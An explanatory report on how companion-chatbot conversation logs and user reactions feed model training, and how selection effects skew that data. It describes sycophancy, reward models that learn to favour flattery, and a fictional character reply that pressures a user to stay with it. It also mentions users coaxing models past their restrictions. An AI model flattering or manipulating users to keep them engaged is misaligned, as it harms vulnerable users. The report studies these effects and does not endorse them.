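# How training on companion-chatbot conversations skews feedback data and changes models

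## How does a companion chat become training data?

A companion product is a chatbot that people use mainly for friendship, romance, role-play or emotional support. Replika, Character.AI, Chai and Talkie are well-known examples, and Meta offers similar characters inside Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Each runs on a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to continue a conversation. Every chat leaves a conversation log, which records what the user and the model wrote, when they wrote it, and any reactions. Some companies train their next model on these logs. Users then talk to that model, and their conversations become the next set of logs.

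### One message, from log to new model

Suppose a user writes to a character called Tobias: "I told my sister I'm not coming to the wedding. You're the only one who gets it." The model, writing as Tobias, answers: "I do get it. Forget them. Stay here with me tonight." The user taps a heart and writes again four minutes later. The exchange is fictional, but here it follows the route that *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes for Meta's characters in an unusually detailed public account.

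The app stores the message together with the earlier conversation, the description of Tobias, the reply, the heart and the timestamps. Filters then remove anything that fails a privacy or safety check. If the user had typed the sister's phone number, the privacy rules should have caught it, but this message probably passes.

Most messages that pass still never reach a training run, because there are far too many of them. Meta's software turns each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together, and thins out the near-duplicates. If ten thousand people wrote about family quarrels that night, only some of their messages remain. The software then adjusts the mixture so that at least 10% of the samples come from the first turn of a conversation and no character supplies more than 3%. For other properties, such as language or the user's apparent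 purpose, the engineers either match the original traffic or set their own targets.

A paid annotator may now read the conversation and compare Tobias's answer with an alternative, such as "That sounds like a hard call. What did she say?" The annotator picks the more engaging of the two, or rewrites a weak one. Meta changed its questions to annotators over time but always asked whether the reply was a false refusal, meaning that it declined a request the model should have answered, and whether it was a stock phrase that kept turning up. Neither question covers a reply that goes along with the user when it should have objected. Meta handles unsafe replies separately, with classifiers and safety training data, though "Forget them" would probably not set off a safety classifier.

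### How the training works

Supervised fine-tuning is the simplest method. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers to make it more likely to write the replies in a set of example conversations. According to the RLHF Book, a textbook on training models from human feedback, this stage mostly teaches format and basic instruction-following, while later training on preferences mostly shapes style. Style is a large part of why customers use a companion product.

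Preference training usually needs a reward model, a second model that predicts how good a reply is or which reaction it will get. Meta built both kinds. The first kind learns from annotators' comparisons and gives each reply a score. Training fits the scores to a standard formula, in which the chance that a person prefers a reply scoring *a* to one scoring *b* is 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b)). Equal scores give a 50% chance, and a one-point lead gives about 73%. The second kind learns from reactions and estimates the probability of, for example, a heart, given the conversation and the reply. Nie and colleagues rely mainly on annotators' preferences and use reactions as a supplement, because reactions remain noisy even after heavy filtering.

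In rejection sampling, a model writes several new replies to the stored conversation about the wedding, the reward model scores them, and the best one joins the fine-tuning set if it clears a threshold. The reply that the user marked with a heart may not be in that set. Training still uses the user's side of the situation from the log, along with what the reward model has learned from many such hearts. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes a lighter version of the technique in the app Chai, which generated several replies and showed the user only the top-scoring one, without changing the chat model.

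In reinforcement learning, the model writes replies, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. A penalty keeps the model close to an earlier version of itself. In simplified form, training maximises the average score minus β times the distance from that version, where β sets the strength of the penalty. Meta keeps the stored conversation fixed and trains the model only on the final reply, so the score doesn't directly account for what a reply like "Stay here with me tonight" leads to over the following week. Before this stage, Meta also uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of better and worse replies without a separate reward model, to make small fixes for urgent safety and style problems.

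The candidate model then goes through an A/B test, an experiment that randomly assigns users to two versions of a product and compares what they do. Meta typically gives the new model and the current one 10% of traffic each and reads the results after a week. If Meta deploys the new model, its chats produce new logs. The whole cycle runs in batches. *Building and Aligning a Dialogue LLM with User Data and RL*, a blog by practitioners who do not name their company, describes the same cycle and says that no weights change while users are chatting.

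### What companies take a reaction to mean

A user signal is any user behaviour that a company treats as a judgement of a reply. The table combines the signals listed by Nie et al. and Irvine et al.

| Signal | What the company records | Usual reading |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up or down | A tap on one reply | Helpful and accurate, or poor and unhelpful |
| Heart | A "love" reaction to one reply | The reply struck an emotional chord |
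| Star rating | One to four stars; Chai asks about 5% of replies | Enough stars mean an engaging reply |
| Regenerated reply | The user asks for another version | The first version did not satisfy |
| Written feedback | A comment on the reply | Something needs fixing, and here is what |
| Continuing to chat | Another message, within ten minutes at Meta | The reply held the user's interest |
| Returning another day | Activity on, say, day 1 or day 30 | The product as a whole is worth coming back to |

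These readings are assumptions, some of them rather bold. Chai labels a reply engaging if the user sends at least *K* more messages after it. With *K* set to 1, a conversation with ten replies yields nine successes and one failure. The last reply counts as the failure, even if the user stopped because they fell asleep. Whether a user returns on day 30 is closer to Chai's ultimate goal, but measuring it requires keeping a group of users on the same model for a month, and a return visit does not show which reply brought the user back. These drawbacks explain the interest in quicker substitutes.

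Users may regenerate a reply because it failed or because they care a great deal about the scene. Chai treats a regenerated reply as a bad one. But MiniMax, the company behind the role-play apps Talkie and Xingye, reports in *Worlds to Dream, Stories to Live* that regenerations cluster at turning points in a story, such as a confession of love, where users try version after version until the moment feels right. MiniMax also found that session duration predicts satisfaction much better than the number of turns does, whereas Chai's main measure of success in its experiments, mean conversation length, counts messages.

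### Why companies want the logs

The most obvious reason to train on users' reactions is cost. Irvine and colleagues point out that contractors usually rank tens of thousands of replies for each system. This is slow and expensive, and contractors struggle to judge how engaging a reply would be. A companion service can collect reactions as people use it, at almost no extra cost. Chai's dataset holds 50 million partial conversations, each ending in a reply and the reactions to it.

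The technical argument is that real users know what they want, while annotators have to guess. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) object in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* that annotators judge isolated prompts in an artificial setting, and that the amount of annotated data depends on the labelling budget rather than on use. The researchers examined WildChat, a public collection of more than a million conversations with ChatGPT. In about 26.5% of user messages, people tried again and gave some feedback on the previous answer, while only 1.25% of messages were praise. Users therefore give a great deal of feedback in ordinary text, without pressing a rating button. WildChat requests were also more varied in meaning than those in two annotated datasets, though one of the two came close (0.848 against 0.865 on the researchers' measure).

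How far this carries over to companion apps is uncertain. In a sample of 5,000 WildChat users, 84.5% leaned towards serious, professional answers and 4.9% towards casual and friendly ones. The proportions are probably different among people talking to a companion like Tobias.

A reward model also goes out of date soon after a company stops collecting new data. A Meta reward model trained on data up to September 2024 picked the preferred reply in 72.5% of that month's comparisons but 57.2% of October's, where guessing would score 50%.

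Companies also have a business reason to train on companion chats. In *Your Companion Chatbot is Feeding on Your Data*, the Center for Humane Technology, an advocacy group critical of these products, argues that chats improve the model, a better model draws people into more chats, and investors fund the cycle. It cites the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which saw great potential value in apps like Character.AI because they connect user engagement back to the model. Chai's researchers named the same cycle, a "data fly-wheel", as their aim for future work.

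Still, chat logs have not replaced paid annotators. Meta relies on annotators for its main reward, and MiniMax gets its preference signals from a large paid team that uses the live product as customers would.

### Two early systems

The idea is older than the current apps. *Learning from Dialogue after Deployment* (Hancock, Bordes and colleagues, 2019) describes a "self-feeding" chatbot built to learn from the conversations it has after its training is over, which is when most of a chatbot's conversations take place. At each turn, the system estimated the other person's satisfaction from 0 to 1. If the estimate was above 0.5, it saved what the person said next as an example of good conversation. If it was below 0.5, the bot apologised, asked what it should have said instead, and saved the answer.

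Hancock and colleagues tested whether the bot could pick the right next line out of twenty. With 20,000 ordinary training examples, adding 60,000 examples of each type saved from chat logs raised its accuracy from 30.3% to 39.7%. With 131,000 ordinary examples, the gain shrank, from 44.7% to 46.3%. The users were crowdworkers told to chat naturally, so the experiment offers little evidence about what a model would learn from companion-app customers. The researchers also warned that a bot that trains on its own lines can reinforce its own failings, and they used only the human's words as text to imitate.

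Microsoft's XiaoIce, a companion chatbot that launched in China in 2014, had no such restriction. By May 2018, it had accumulated more than 30 billion pairs of messages and replies from its own chats, according to *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2018). When a user sent a message, the system searched a database of such pairs for up to 400 candidate replies and ranked them alongside newly written ones. About 70% of its replies came from its own past conversations. Microsoft also used the database to train the component that wrote new replies.

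Microsoft kept in the data only empathetic replies that suited XiaoIce's persona, an affectionate and reliable 18-year-old girl. To create that persona, the designers had sorted millions of users by whether their conversations contained swearing, bullying or inappropriate requests, found that most of the "desired" users were young women, and modelled the character accordingly. This is a deliberate selection effect, a distortion that arises because some people, messages or reactions are more likely than others to enter the data.

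### Companies that train and companies that rent

Not every companion app turns chats into training data. Character.AI at first built its models from scratch. In August 2024 it said it would make more use of other firms' models and put more resources into post-training, the stages that follow a model's initial training on general text (quoted in Willison, 2024). A year later, *Character.AI Enhances Engagement with New Open-Source Models* (Pinkston, 2025) reported that the company was tuning open-source models with user feedback, through supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning, so an app can train on feedback from its own users even when it starts with another firm's model.

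Other apps can rent a supplier's model, sending it each message and displaying the answer. MiniMax offers its role-play model to developers in this way, and its *Model Overview* describes role settings and sample messages that let a developer shape a character without training. Such an app may hold very intimate logs and train nothing on them. Whether the supplier trains on the messages depends on its terms. The Center for Humane Technology states that Character.AI, Replika and others train on chats, but not every app with a companion necessarily does.

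### Skew and direction

Two questions about this practice need separate answers. Is the data skewed? And does training on it make models more compliant, or darker?

Whether data is skewed depends on which group it is meant to represent. Meta's logs might represent the users of Meta's characters quite well but still be a poor guide to what people want from a homework helper built on the same model.

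A more compliant model is more likely to agree with, flatter or obey the user, even when it should refuse or disagree. A model that only stops refusing harmless requests has improved and does not count as more compliant here. Sycophancy is a form of compliance in which the model tells users what they want to hear, even when it is inaccurate or against their interests. A darker model produces more hostile, coercive, manipulative, self-harm-related or unwanted sexual content. Consensual adult content counts separately, because an adult asking for an erotic scene and getting one is different from a companion character bringing up sex unprompted.

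Whether the feedback data is skewed and whether training on it harms the model are separate questions. If most people enjoy flattery, a representative sample of their heart reactions will still reward it, and a badly skewed log may do little harm if annotators and filters outweigh it. A character can also manipulate a user without being compliant, as when it pressures the user to stay. Tobias did some of both when he took the user's side about the wedding and then asked for the rest of the evening.

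## Whose conversations fill the logs, and what are they about?

Each message in a conversation log counts equally, so a user who writes twenty times as much as another gets twenty times the weight. In a hypothetical app with 100 users, ten people each send 200 messages a day, half of them romantic or sexual. The other ninety each send 10 messages a day, a tenth of them romantic or sexual.

| Group | Users | Messages a day | Romantic or sexual |
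|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy users | 10 | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Light users | 90 | 900 | 90 |
| Everyone | 100 | 2,900 | 1,090 |

The romantic or sexual share averages 14% across users, because ten people are at 50% and ninety are at 10%. Across the whole log, the share is 1,090 out of 2,900, or about 38%. Both figures are correct, but a company that draws training examples at random from the log will get a share of about 38%, and a tenth of its customers will have written 69% of the examples.

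The gap appears only if heavy users talk about different things from everyone else. In general:

share of messages = average user's share + covariance(volume, share) / average volume

The covariance measures the extent to which people who write more also have a higher romantic share. In the invented app, the sum is 0.14 + 6.84/29, or about 0.38. If everyone had the same romantic share, the covariance would be zero and the log would match the average user, even if some people wrote much more than others.

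### How uneven is the use?

The closest measurements come from ChatGPT, a general assistant. In a joint study by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) ran automatic classifiers over more than 3 million conversations. Each classifier gives a language model one question, such as whether the assistant used a pet name like "honey". The researchers also followed a group of heavy users who had each ranked among the top 1,000 senders of voice-mode messages on at least one day.

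Even among these heavy users, a small minority supplied most of the emotional talk. Of the roughly 6,000 who spoke mainly English, most set off a typical classifier in fewer than 1% of their conversations, or never. In the top tenth, the classifiers fired regularly, and for a few people they fired in more than half of their conversations.

The same project included a 28-day randomised trial, which 981 of 2,539 recruits completed. Participants who were lonelier at the start showed more emotional cues in their chats, and those who used ChatGPT longest ended up more dependent on it and socialised less. The researchers randomly assigned participants to voice or text and to different tasks, but participants chose how long to chat, so long use may be a cause or a symptom of dependence. The trial's full report, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025),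 cautions that high usage alone cannot explain the outcomes.

Heavy users don't always make a log more intimate. In *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) followed 11,905 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot and found that the most active ones used it for more complex and more professional work. They had differed from other users since their early conversations, and individual users' habits barely changed over six months. If companion users are similar, a company can't use its heaviest users' messages to predict what other users will want later.

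Public counts of messages per user are scarce for companion products. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (Kieserman, Mai and colleagues, 2026) instead counts messages per character, using the pages of 5.76 million Character.AI bots, which show how many messages people have exchanged with each one. The median bot had 733 exchanges. Among 1,468 of the most popular English-language bots, the median was 28.8 million. The 734 bots in the upper half of the popular sample therefore had at least ten times as many exchanges as the 2.9 million least popular bots combined.

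Many of the user-written descriptions of these bots set up an intimate role-play, often with a man who holds some power over the user. The researchers did not see the chats, though, and a description shows only what the bot's creator wanted. Meta's cap on each character's share of a sample would limit this kind of concentration, but a heavy user can still take up a large share by messaging many characters.

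### Who uses companion apps?

In *The Rise of AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI. About three quarters were 35 or younger, half had used the app for more than a year, and 59.5% were in a relationship. Only 11.8% chose companionship as their main reason for using chatbots, but 51% used words such as "friend" or "partner" in their own descriptions of their chatbot.

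People with fewer close friends and relatives were more likely to name companionship as their main reason for using chatbots, and they told chatbots more about themselves. Users who came mainly for companionship also reported lower well-being. But single people used chatbots less intensely and were slightly less likely to want companionship. The researchers suggest that many single people have plenty of friends.

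A one-time survey can't show whether unhappy people seek out companion chatbots or whether the chatbots reduce people's contact with others. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) points towards the second explanation, linking sustained companionship to less human interaction and, through that, to lower well-being. In either case, people with few confidants seem to supply more of the personal material in the logs.

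Zhang and colleagues recruited survey participants through Prolific, a website for paid studies. They accepted only adults who had used Character.AI for over a month and talked to at least three bots, which excluded minors, newcomers and anyone who talked to only one character.

*The AI Amplifier Effect* (2026) repeats a 2023 figure that about 40% of Replika's users described their AI as a romantic partner or spouse, whereas under 12% of Zhang and colleagues' respondents described their chatbot in romantic terms. Differences between the products may explain much of this gap, since Replika gives each user one companion to customise and Character.AI offers millions of characters.

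*My Boyfriend is AI* (2025) examined 1,506 posts from a Reddit community for people with AI companions. In 72.1% of the posts, the writer either was single or did not mention a human partner, and the analysis did not separate the two groups. Emotional dependency or addiction was described in 9.5% of posts. People who join such a forum are probably more attached to their companions than the typical user, so neither figure is a good estimate for all of an app's users.

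### Romance and sex in general-purpose logs

Two public collections of conversations are large enough to show what people ask of general assistants. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) built the first, *WildChat*, by giving people free access to the models behind ChatGPT in return for permission to publish their chats. In *AI Fiction in the Wild*, Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh (2026) searched its English conversations for stories, role-play and erotica. The second, *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), comes from a website where visitors try out and compare models.

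OpenRouter passes requests from apps and developers to hundreds of models, so its traffic mixes companion apps with coding tools and other uses. In *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) measured that traffic in tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model reads and writes.

| Study | Sample | Classifier | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | WildChat, 1.04 million conversations, 2023–24 | OpenAI's moderation tool | About 5% of user messages sexual |
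| Gupta and colleagues | WildChat, 573,453 English conversations | OpenAI's o4-mini, reading the first three exchanges | 34% fiction; 10% sexually explicit |
| Zheng and colleagues | One million conversations with 25 models, April–August 2023 | OpenAI's moderation tool | 3.4% of conversations sexual |
| Aubakirova and colleagues | About 0.25% of OpenRouter requests, from customers who opted in, May–November 2025 | Google's text classifier, reading up to 1,000 characters of the prompt | Role-play about 52% of tokens on open-weight models; 15.4% of role-play tokens on all models "adult" |

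The pattern in the invented app also appears in WildChat, where 2% of the people who asked for fiction produced more than 80% of the fiction conversations. When Gupta and colleagues counted only one conversation per user, fiction fell from 34% of the collection to 7.1%. One user spent more than 30 conversations rewriting the same story about a news editor who travels back in time to stop her parents' marriage. Zhao and colleagues found a similar pattern in attempts to get around the model's restrictions. One widely shared prompt, "Narotica", appeared 3,903 times but came from only 211 users.

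The measured share also depends on the classifier. Gupta and colleagues checked o4-mini against 300 conversations that they had labelled by hand. Of the conversations it flagged as explicit, 84% were, but it flagged only 69% of the explicit ones. If those rates held for the whole collection, the true share would be about 12% rather than 10%, though 300 conversations is a small sample for this correction. Zhao and colleagues ran a second tool, Detoxify, alongside OpenAI's. At least one of the tools flagged 10.46% of user messages as toxic, a label that covers sexual content, but only 3.73% were flagged by both. The researchers read the messages that only one tool had flagged and found that most were toxic, so a figure from a single tool is probably too low.

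The collections also attracted different kinds of users. WildChat was free and required no account, which Gupta and colleagues think may have drawn people who wanted to push the model towards explicit or prohibited content. Hicke and Tomlinson found that WildChat use most resembled that of Copilot's most active users. Over the period they studied, text generation grew from 23% to 55% of tasks in WildChat and from 6% to 12% in Copilot.

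People came to Zheng and colleagues' site largely to test models. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) finds that adversarial and explicit prompts come early in such sessions. The moderation tool flagged visitors' own messages in 23% of conversations with a model called Vicuna-33B, but in only 3% of those with the smaller Vicuna-13B. Perhaps people had heard that one model was more permissive. Scripts may also have contributed, since the researchers found batches of near-identical prompts. Whatever the reason, the product influenced what people wrote, and an app that allows erotic scenes will presumably attract people who want them.

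OpenRouter's 52% figure for role-play covers only open-weight models, which anyone can download and which often have looser content filters. Across all models, programming accounted for more than half of the tokens by late 2025. The role-play category also includes role-playing games and everything Google's classifier labels adult, so it doesn't measure companionship. Counting tokens also gives long chats extra weight, because an app usually resends the earlier conversation with each new message.

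Companionship without role-play is harder to find with such tools. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) instead examined the role participants gave ChatGPT in their own chat histories. ChatGPT was a companion in 14.2% of turns, an adviser in 47.6% and an assistant in the rest, and the companion role grew over time.

### What people say to a companion

These percentages are much higher in chats from a companion product. In Zhang and colleagues' study, 237 of the survey participants also donated Character.AI chats, which totalled 4,664 sessions and 464,687 messages. A Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters summarised each session, and GPT-4o sorted the summaries into themes. Emotional and social support appeared in 80.3% of sessions, romantic or intimate role-play in 68.0%, and "risky and dark" role-play in 30.7%.

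These figures are not comparable with the 5% or 10% from WildChat. A session averaged about 100 messages and could have several themes, so a theme found in 68% of sessions may account for a much smaller share of messages. The themes are also broad. "Risky and dark" included a talk about making and selling methamphetamine and an absurd argument about diets and economics that descended into insults. The romantic theme covers both cuddling and explicit scenes, so the study gives no separate figure for sexual content.

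Sex looks much rarer in public forums. According to *Me and My Bot* (2026), sexual role-play was the main subject of fewer than 8% of relationship-related posts in Reddit communities about AI companions, while companionship and romance were each the main subject of about six times as many. Some of these forums ban explicit material, and people may not want to discuss their sex lives with strangers. But in *I tell him everything that I do*, Henriksen, Asadi and colleagues read 111 Reddit threads by Replika users and found that people had shared their sexual preferences, mental health problems and details of their personal lives with the chatbot.

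### Who donates their chats?

Research samples also have selection effects. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), 16 people who had dated AI companions chose which chat excerpts to show the researchers, who warn that stigma may have influenced who came forward and what they shared.

Zhang and colleagues' sample was larger, but it shrank at every step. Of 2,836 people who enrolled, 1,417 were eligible, 1,131 finished the survey and 237 donated chats in exchange for an extra $20. Donors had to install a browser extension and upload a file. They chose which conversations to include and could black out parts of them.

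The supplement to *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being* (Nature Human Behaviour, 2026) compares survey respondents who donated their conversations with those who didn't. Single people had about 50% higher odds of donating, other things being equal. Donors had also used Character.AI for longer, disclosed more to chatbots and reported lower well-being.

The supplement is inconsistent about how intensely donors used chatbots. The text describes them as more intense users, but the coefficient in the regression table is clearly negative (−0.57), and the table's caption matches it. If the table is right, donated chats under-represent the heavy users who dominate a company's own logs.

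Zhang and colleagues adjusted for who donated their chats by using a Heckman correction, a method for outcomes that researchers can observe only in people who selected themselves. The first step uses the whole survey to estimate each person's chance of donating from their age, gender, relationship status and time on Character.AI. The second step analyses the donors' chats with an extra variable, which is larger for donors with a lower estimated chance. It is 1.40 for a donor with a 20% chance and 0.35 for one with an 80% chance.

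Someone who seemed unlikely to donate but did probably had an unrecorded reason, such as unusual openness. If well-being rises or falls with the extra variable, that reason is probably related to well-being too, and the analysis can then separate its influence from that of using chatbots for companionship.

The correction relies on strong assumptions, including that the hidden influences follow a bell curve. It works best when some variable affects the decision to donate but not the outcome, such as a payment that varies at random. Zhang and colleagues had no such variable, since all four predictors of donation also appear in their main model of well-being for the donated chats. They also left self-disclosure and intensity of use out of the first step, although donors differed from non-donors on both. The method doesn't correct the 68% figure for romantic role-play, which is a count of donated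 sessions, or recover the conversations that donors withheld.

### What only the companies can count

Companies rarely publish how much their heavy and light users write, or what share of each group's messages is romantic or sexual, so we usually can't fill in the invented app's table for a real one. Nobody outside Replika or Character.AI can say what proportion of their logs is sexual, or how few users wrote the sexual messages. Gupta and colleagues note that recent usage reports from OpenAI and Anthropic did not mention erotic content, though the companies may have counted it under a broader heading.

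Even complete statistics on an app's logs would not show what its model was trained on, because companies can filter the logs first. Meta's safety filters probably remove much of the explicit material, while a company that sells erotic role-play has a commercial reason to keep it, so two apps with identical logs could have very different training sets.

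## How does collecting reactions skew the data further?

Hearts like the one under Tobias's reply are rare. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that users of Meta AI, a general assistant, give a heart to about 0.1% of its messages. At that rate, a company that trains on hearts gets its positive feedback from about one message in a thousand, and users don't pick those messages at random.

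An exchange has to pass four steps before its reaction can influence a model. The chance that it passes all of them is a product:

P(enters the training set) = P(user is still on the product) × P(user sends this message) × P(user reacts to the reply) × P(exchange survives filtering and sampling)

Each probability on the right assumes that the earlier steps have happened. Their product is the exchange's propensity. The term comes from research on recommender systems, the software that suggests films, songs or products, where it means the chance that a rating ends up in the data. If every exchange had the same propensity, the training set would be a small but fair sample.

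Modest differences at each step compound. If companionship chats are 1.5 times as likely as other chats to pass each of the four steps, they are about five times as likely to pass all of them. The steps can also offset each other. An explicit scene might be six times as likely as a recipe to get a heart, but if a safety filter then removes nine in ten explicit scenes, they will be rarer relative to recipes in the training set than they were in the log.

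*Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2020) describes a study that isolated the effect of letting people choose what to rate. Researchers asked people to rate randomly selected items and compared the results with ratings of items people chose themselves. People tended to choose things they liked, and they were more likely to rate something they found especially good or bad.

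### The people who left

Suppose 1,000 people start talking to Tobias. Six hundred enjoy it when he asks them to stay, and four hundred find it uncomfortable. Each week, a tenth of the people left in the first group and half of those left in the second stop using the app. After three weeks, about 437 people from the first group and 50 from the second remain. The share of users who are uncomfortable has fallen from 40% to about 10%, although nobody has changed their mind and the model is the same. Any reactions the company collects from then on come mostly from people who like being asked to stay.

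People who left make up little of the log because they wrote for only a week or two, while others wrote for months. Their last exchange has no heart reaction, but nearly every other exchange lacks one too. If the company treats further messages as a sign of success, leaving for good counts as only one failure.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude, partly for signs of regret. Some users sent a partner or relative a message Claude had drafted, then wrote that they regretted it and that it didn't sound like them. Classifiers detected users acting against their own values on Claude's guidance in only 0.018% of conversations. Sharma and colleagues think the true rate is probably higher, partly because people who regret following a model's advice may never come back to say so.

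Companion apps probably have the same gap in their data. A company could ask former users why they left, but neither Han and colleagues nor Nie and colleagues describe doing so for Meta's models. One of Meta's two main measures in A/B tests, "engagement depth", averages only over users who showed any engagement during the test week, so it can rise if the least interested users stop engaging. The other, "engagement breadth", includes those users, which is a good reason to read the two together.

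Users' reactions are also linked to whether they stay. Han and colleagues checked whether reactions on a user's first day predicted activity between days 8 and 14. A 10-percentage-point increase in the rate of hearts was associated with 8% higher odds of staying. The same increase was associated with 5% higher odds for thumbs-up and 7% lower odds for thumbs-down. The researchers counted this in favour of hearts, since a signal that tracks retention is useful to a company. But it also skews the data further towards users who give hearts often, because they tend to stay and keep giving them.

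### Replies that nobody saw

The second factor, the chance that a user sends a particular message, gives heavy users more weight in the log, which makes the reward model worse. In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on feedback extracted from WildChat. They compared datasets of equal size, one with ten times as many users as the other, and the models trained on more users consistently did better.

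What people write also depends on what the model has already said. Chen and colleagues describe a related problem called exposure bias, in which people can react only to what a system shows them, and an earlier version of the system determined what to show. The log contains the user's reaction to "Stay here with me tonight" but not to "That sounds like a hard call. What did she say?", because the model never sent the second reply. Annotators can compare the two replies, but this records the annotators' preference rather than the user's.

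Exposure bias also makes a missing reaction hard to interpret. To train their reward model, P[Love], Han and colleagues labelled every reply 1 if it had a heart and 0 if it didn't. To give a heart on Meta AI, users have to long-press the message and choose from a menu. Some zeros come from users who disliked the reply, but others come from users who were happy with it and carried on without reacting, or who had never discovered the menu.

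### What earns a reaction

Heart reactions on Meta AI are concentrated in what Han and colleagues call AI bonding, in recommendations and in personal writing. In a sample of replies that got hearts, the researchers commonly found encouragement, warm closings to the conversation, and factual answers that seemed correct to the user. Messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get a heart. The reward model they trained distinguished poorly between factual and non-factual replies, and they concluded it was probably useful only for improving tone or style.

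Thumbs-up are similarly skewed by how conversations end. Nie and colleagues found that users of Meta's characters typically give one at the end of a conversation, when the model is thanking them or wishing them a good night. A reward model trained on such data learns to score pleasantries highly. The researchers compare this to the sycophancy that OpenAI identified in ChatGPT.

The timing of reactions also puts clarifying questions at a disadvantage. Suppose the user asks Tobias for help with a letter to the sister, and he first asks what the user most wants her to know. The user answers, Tobias writes a good letter, and the letter gets the thumbs-up. The question made the letter better, but it has no thumbs-up in the data. Nie and colleagues saw this pattern in their data and found that it led reward models to favour long answers over clarifying questions.

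A user's reaction to a reply can also reflect earlier turns. Someone who has been enjoying the conversation for half an hour may give a heart to the next reply regardless of its quality. Nie and colleagues report that their reward models relied too heavily on how satisfied the user had sounded in previous turns and too little on the quality of the latest reply.

The direction of the skew depends on the button. Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, assume that unhappy users are the ones more likely to react when an assistant offers both a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down. In their notation, Y is 1 if a reply was satisfactory and R is 1 if the user rated it, and the problem is that

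P(R = 1 | Y = 0) > P(R = 1 | Y = 1)

The average rating then describes only the replies that people rated. Morandi and Viswanathan cite a deployed system whose ratings suggested that 34% of its answers were good, when the corrected estimate was 83%. This gap would arise if dissatisfied users were about nine and a half times as likely as satisfied users to leave a rating. Hearts can't make a model look worse than it is in this way, because users can't express displeasure with one. Feedback in ordinary text is more like the thumbs. WildChat users seldom praise a reply, and Peng and colleagues classified 17% of these users' follow-up messages as negative. The same model could therefore look popular in its heart data and unpopular in its written feedback.

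People who rate replies may also differ from other users in ways that change over time. Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 rated Claude interactions from late 2024 to late 2025. They found a growing share in which the model might distort a user's beliefs, make moral judgements for the user or take over personal decisions. They could not tell whether the model, its users or the mix of people giving ratings had changed. As models improve, for instance, fewer people complain about broken code, so emotional conversations make up more of the feedback even if their number stays the same. Interactions with these risks also got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. But users were rating whole conversations, and nobody knows how they would have rated a more careful reply.

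### Refusals

People rarely give a heart to a refusal, even when the model was right to refuse. Han and colleagues found that P[Love] sometimes gave valid refusals low scores for this reason. They tried removing these examples with a simple safety classifier, but this helped only slightly, so they left the data largely unfiltered and relied on a separate safety reward during training.

Peng and colleagues found the same bias in WildChat and measured its effect. Among about 186,000 labelled examples, they found roughly 572 in which a user had complained about a justified refusal, and they corrected those labels. They trained one reward model with the corrections and another without them. On a test where the right response was to refuse, accuracy was 90.4% with the corrections and 28.5% without them. On harmless requests, where the right response was to answer, it was 72.0% with them and 97.0%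 without. The uncorrected model had learned to score almost any answer above a refusal, even though the mislabelled examples made up only about 0.3% of the data. So few labels probably had this effect because the dataset contained little else about refusals.

However, refusals do not explain most complaints. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) found that refusals made up less than 3% of replies in both WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, and were about as common among praised replies as among those that drew complaints. Requests whose answers drew praise were slightly more toxic than randomly chosen ones, and the researchers found examples of users praising the model for not refusing. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, some users were trying to get around the model's restrictions and praised it to keep it going with a harmful task. A program that treats "great job!" as a sign of a good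 reply would record these attempts as successes.

Even so, feedback contains information that is hard to get elsewhere. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) compared revised answers written with and without access to the user's feedback. The revisions that used the feedback fixed the user's problem much more often, but language models acting as judges frequently preferred the worse version. A company that relied on automatic judges instead of its users would miss such improvements. However, this evidence concerns feedback in which users explain what was wrong, so it may not apply to heart reactions, which show only that someone was pleased.

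### When the topic predicts the heart

Hearts are also unevenly distributed, so a reward model can learn which conversations attract hearts without learning which replies deserve them. In a hypothetical log of a million messages, 200,000 are from companionship conversations and have a heart rate of 0.3%, while the other 800,000 have a rate of 0.05%. Overall, 0.1% of messages have a heart, as on Meta AI, but 60% of the hearts come from companionship.

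Training on the raw log would be wasteful, because a model could be right 99.9% of the time by always predicting "no heart". Han and colleagues therefore raised the share of hearts to 10% of their million-example training set. If they used each heart once, they needed 100,000 hearts, which would take about 100 million messages to find at a rate of 0.1%. In the invented log, keeping all 1,000 messages with hearts and adding 9,000 randomly chosen messages without one gives the same proportion.

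| | Companionship | Other | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages in the log | 200,000 | 800,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Heart rate in the log | 0.3% | 0.05% | 0.1% |
| Hearts, all kept | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |
| Sampled messages without a heart | 1,796 | 7,204 | 9,000 |
| Training examples | 2,396 | 7,604 | 10,000 |
| Training examples with a heart | 25% | 5% | 10% |

About 25% of the companionship examples in this training set have a heart, compared with 5% of the others. Raising the share of hearts increased companionship from 20% of the log to 24% of the training set, but it did not create this difference, because companionship replies were already six times as likely to have a heart. More importantly, the reward model can make fairly good predictions from the topic without using the reply.

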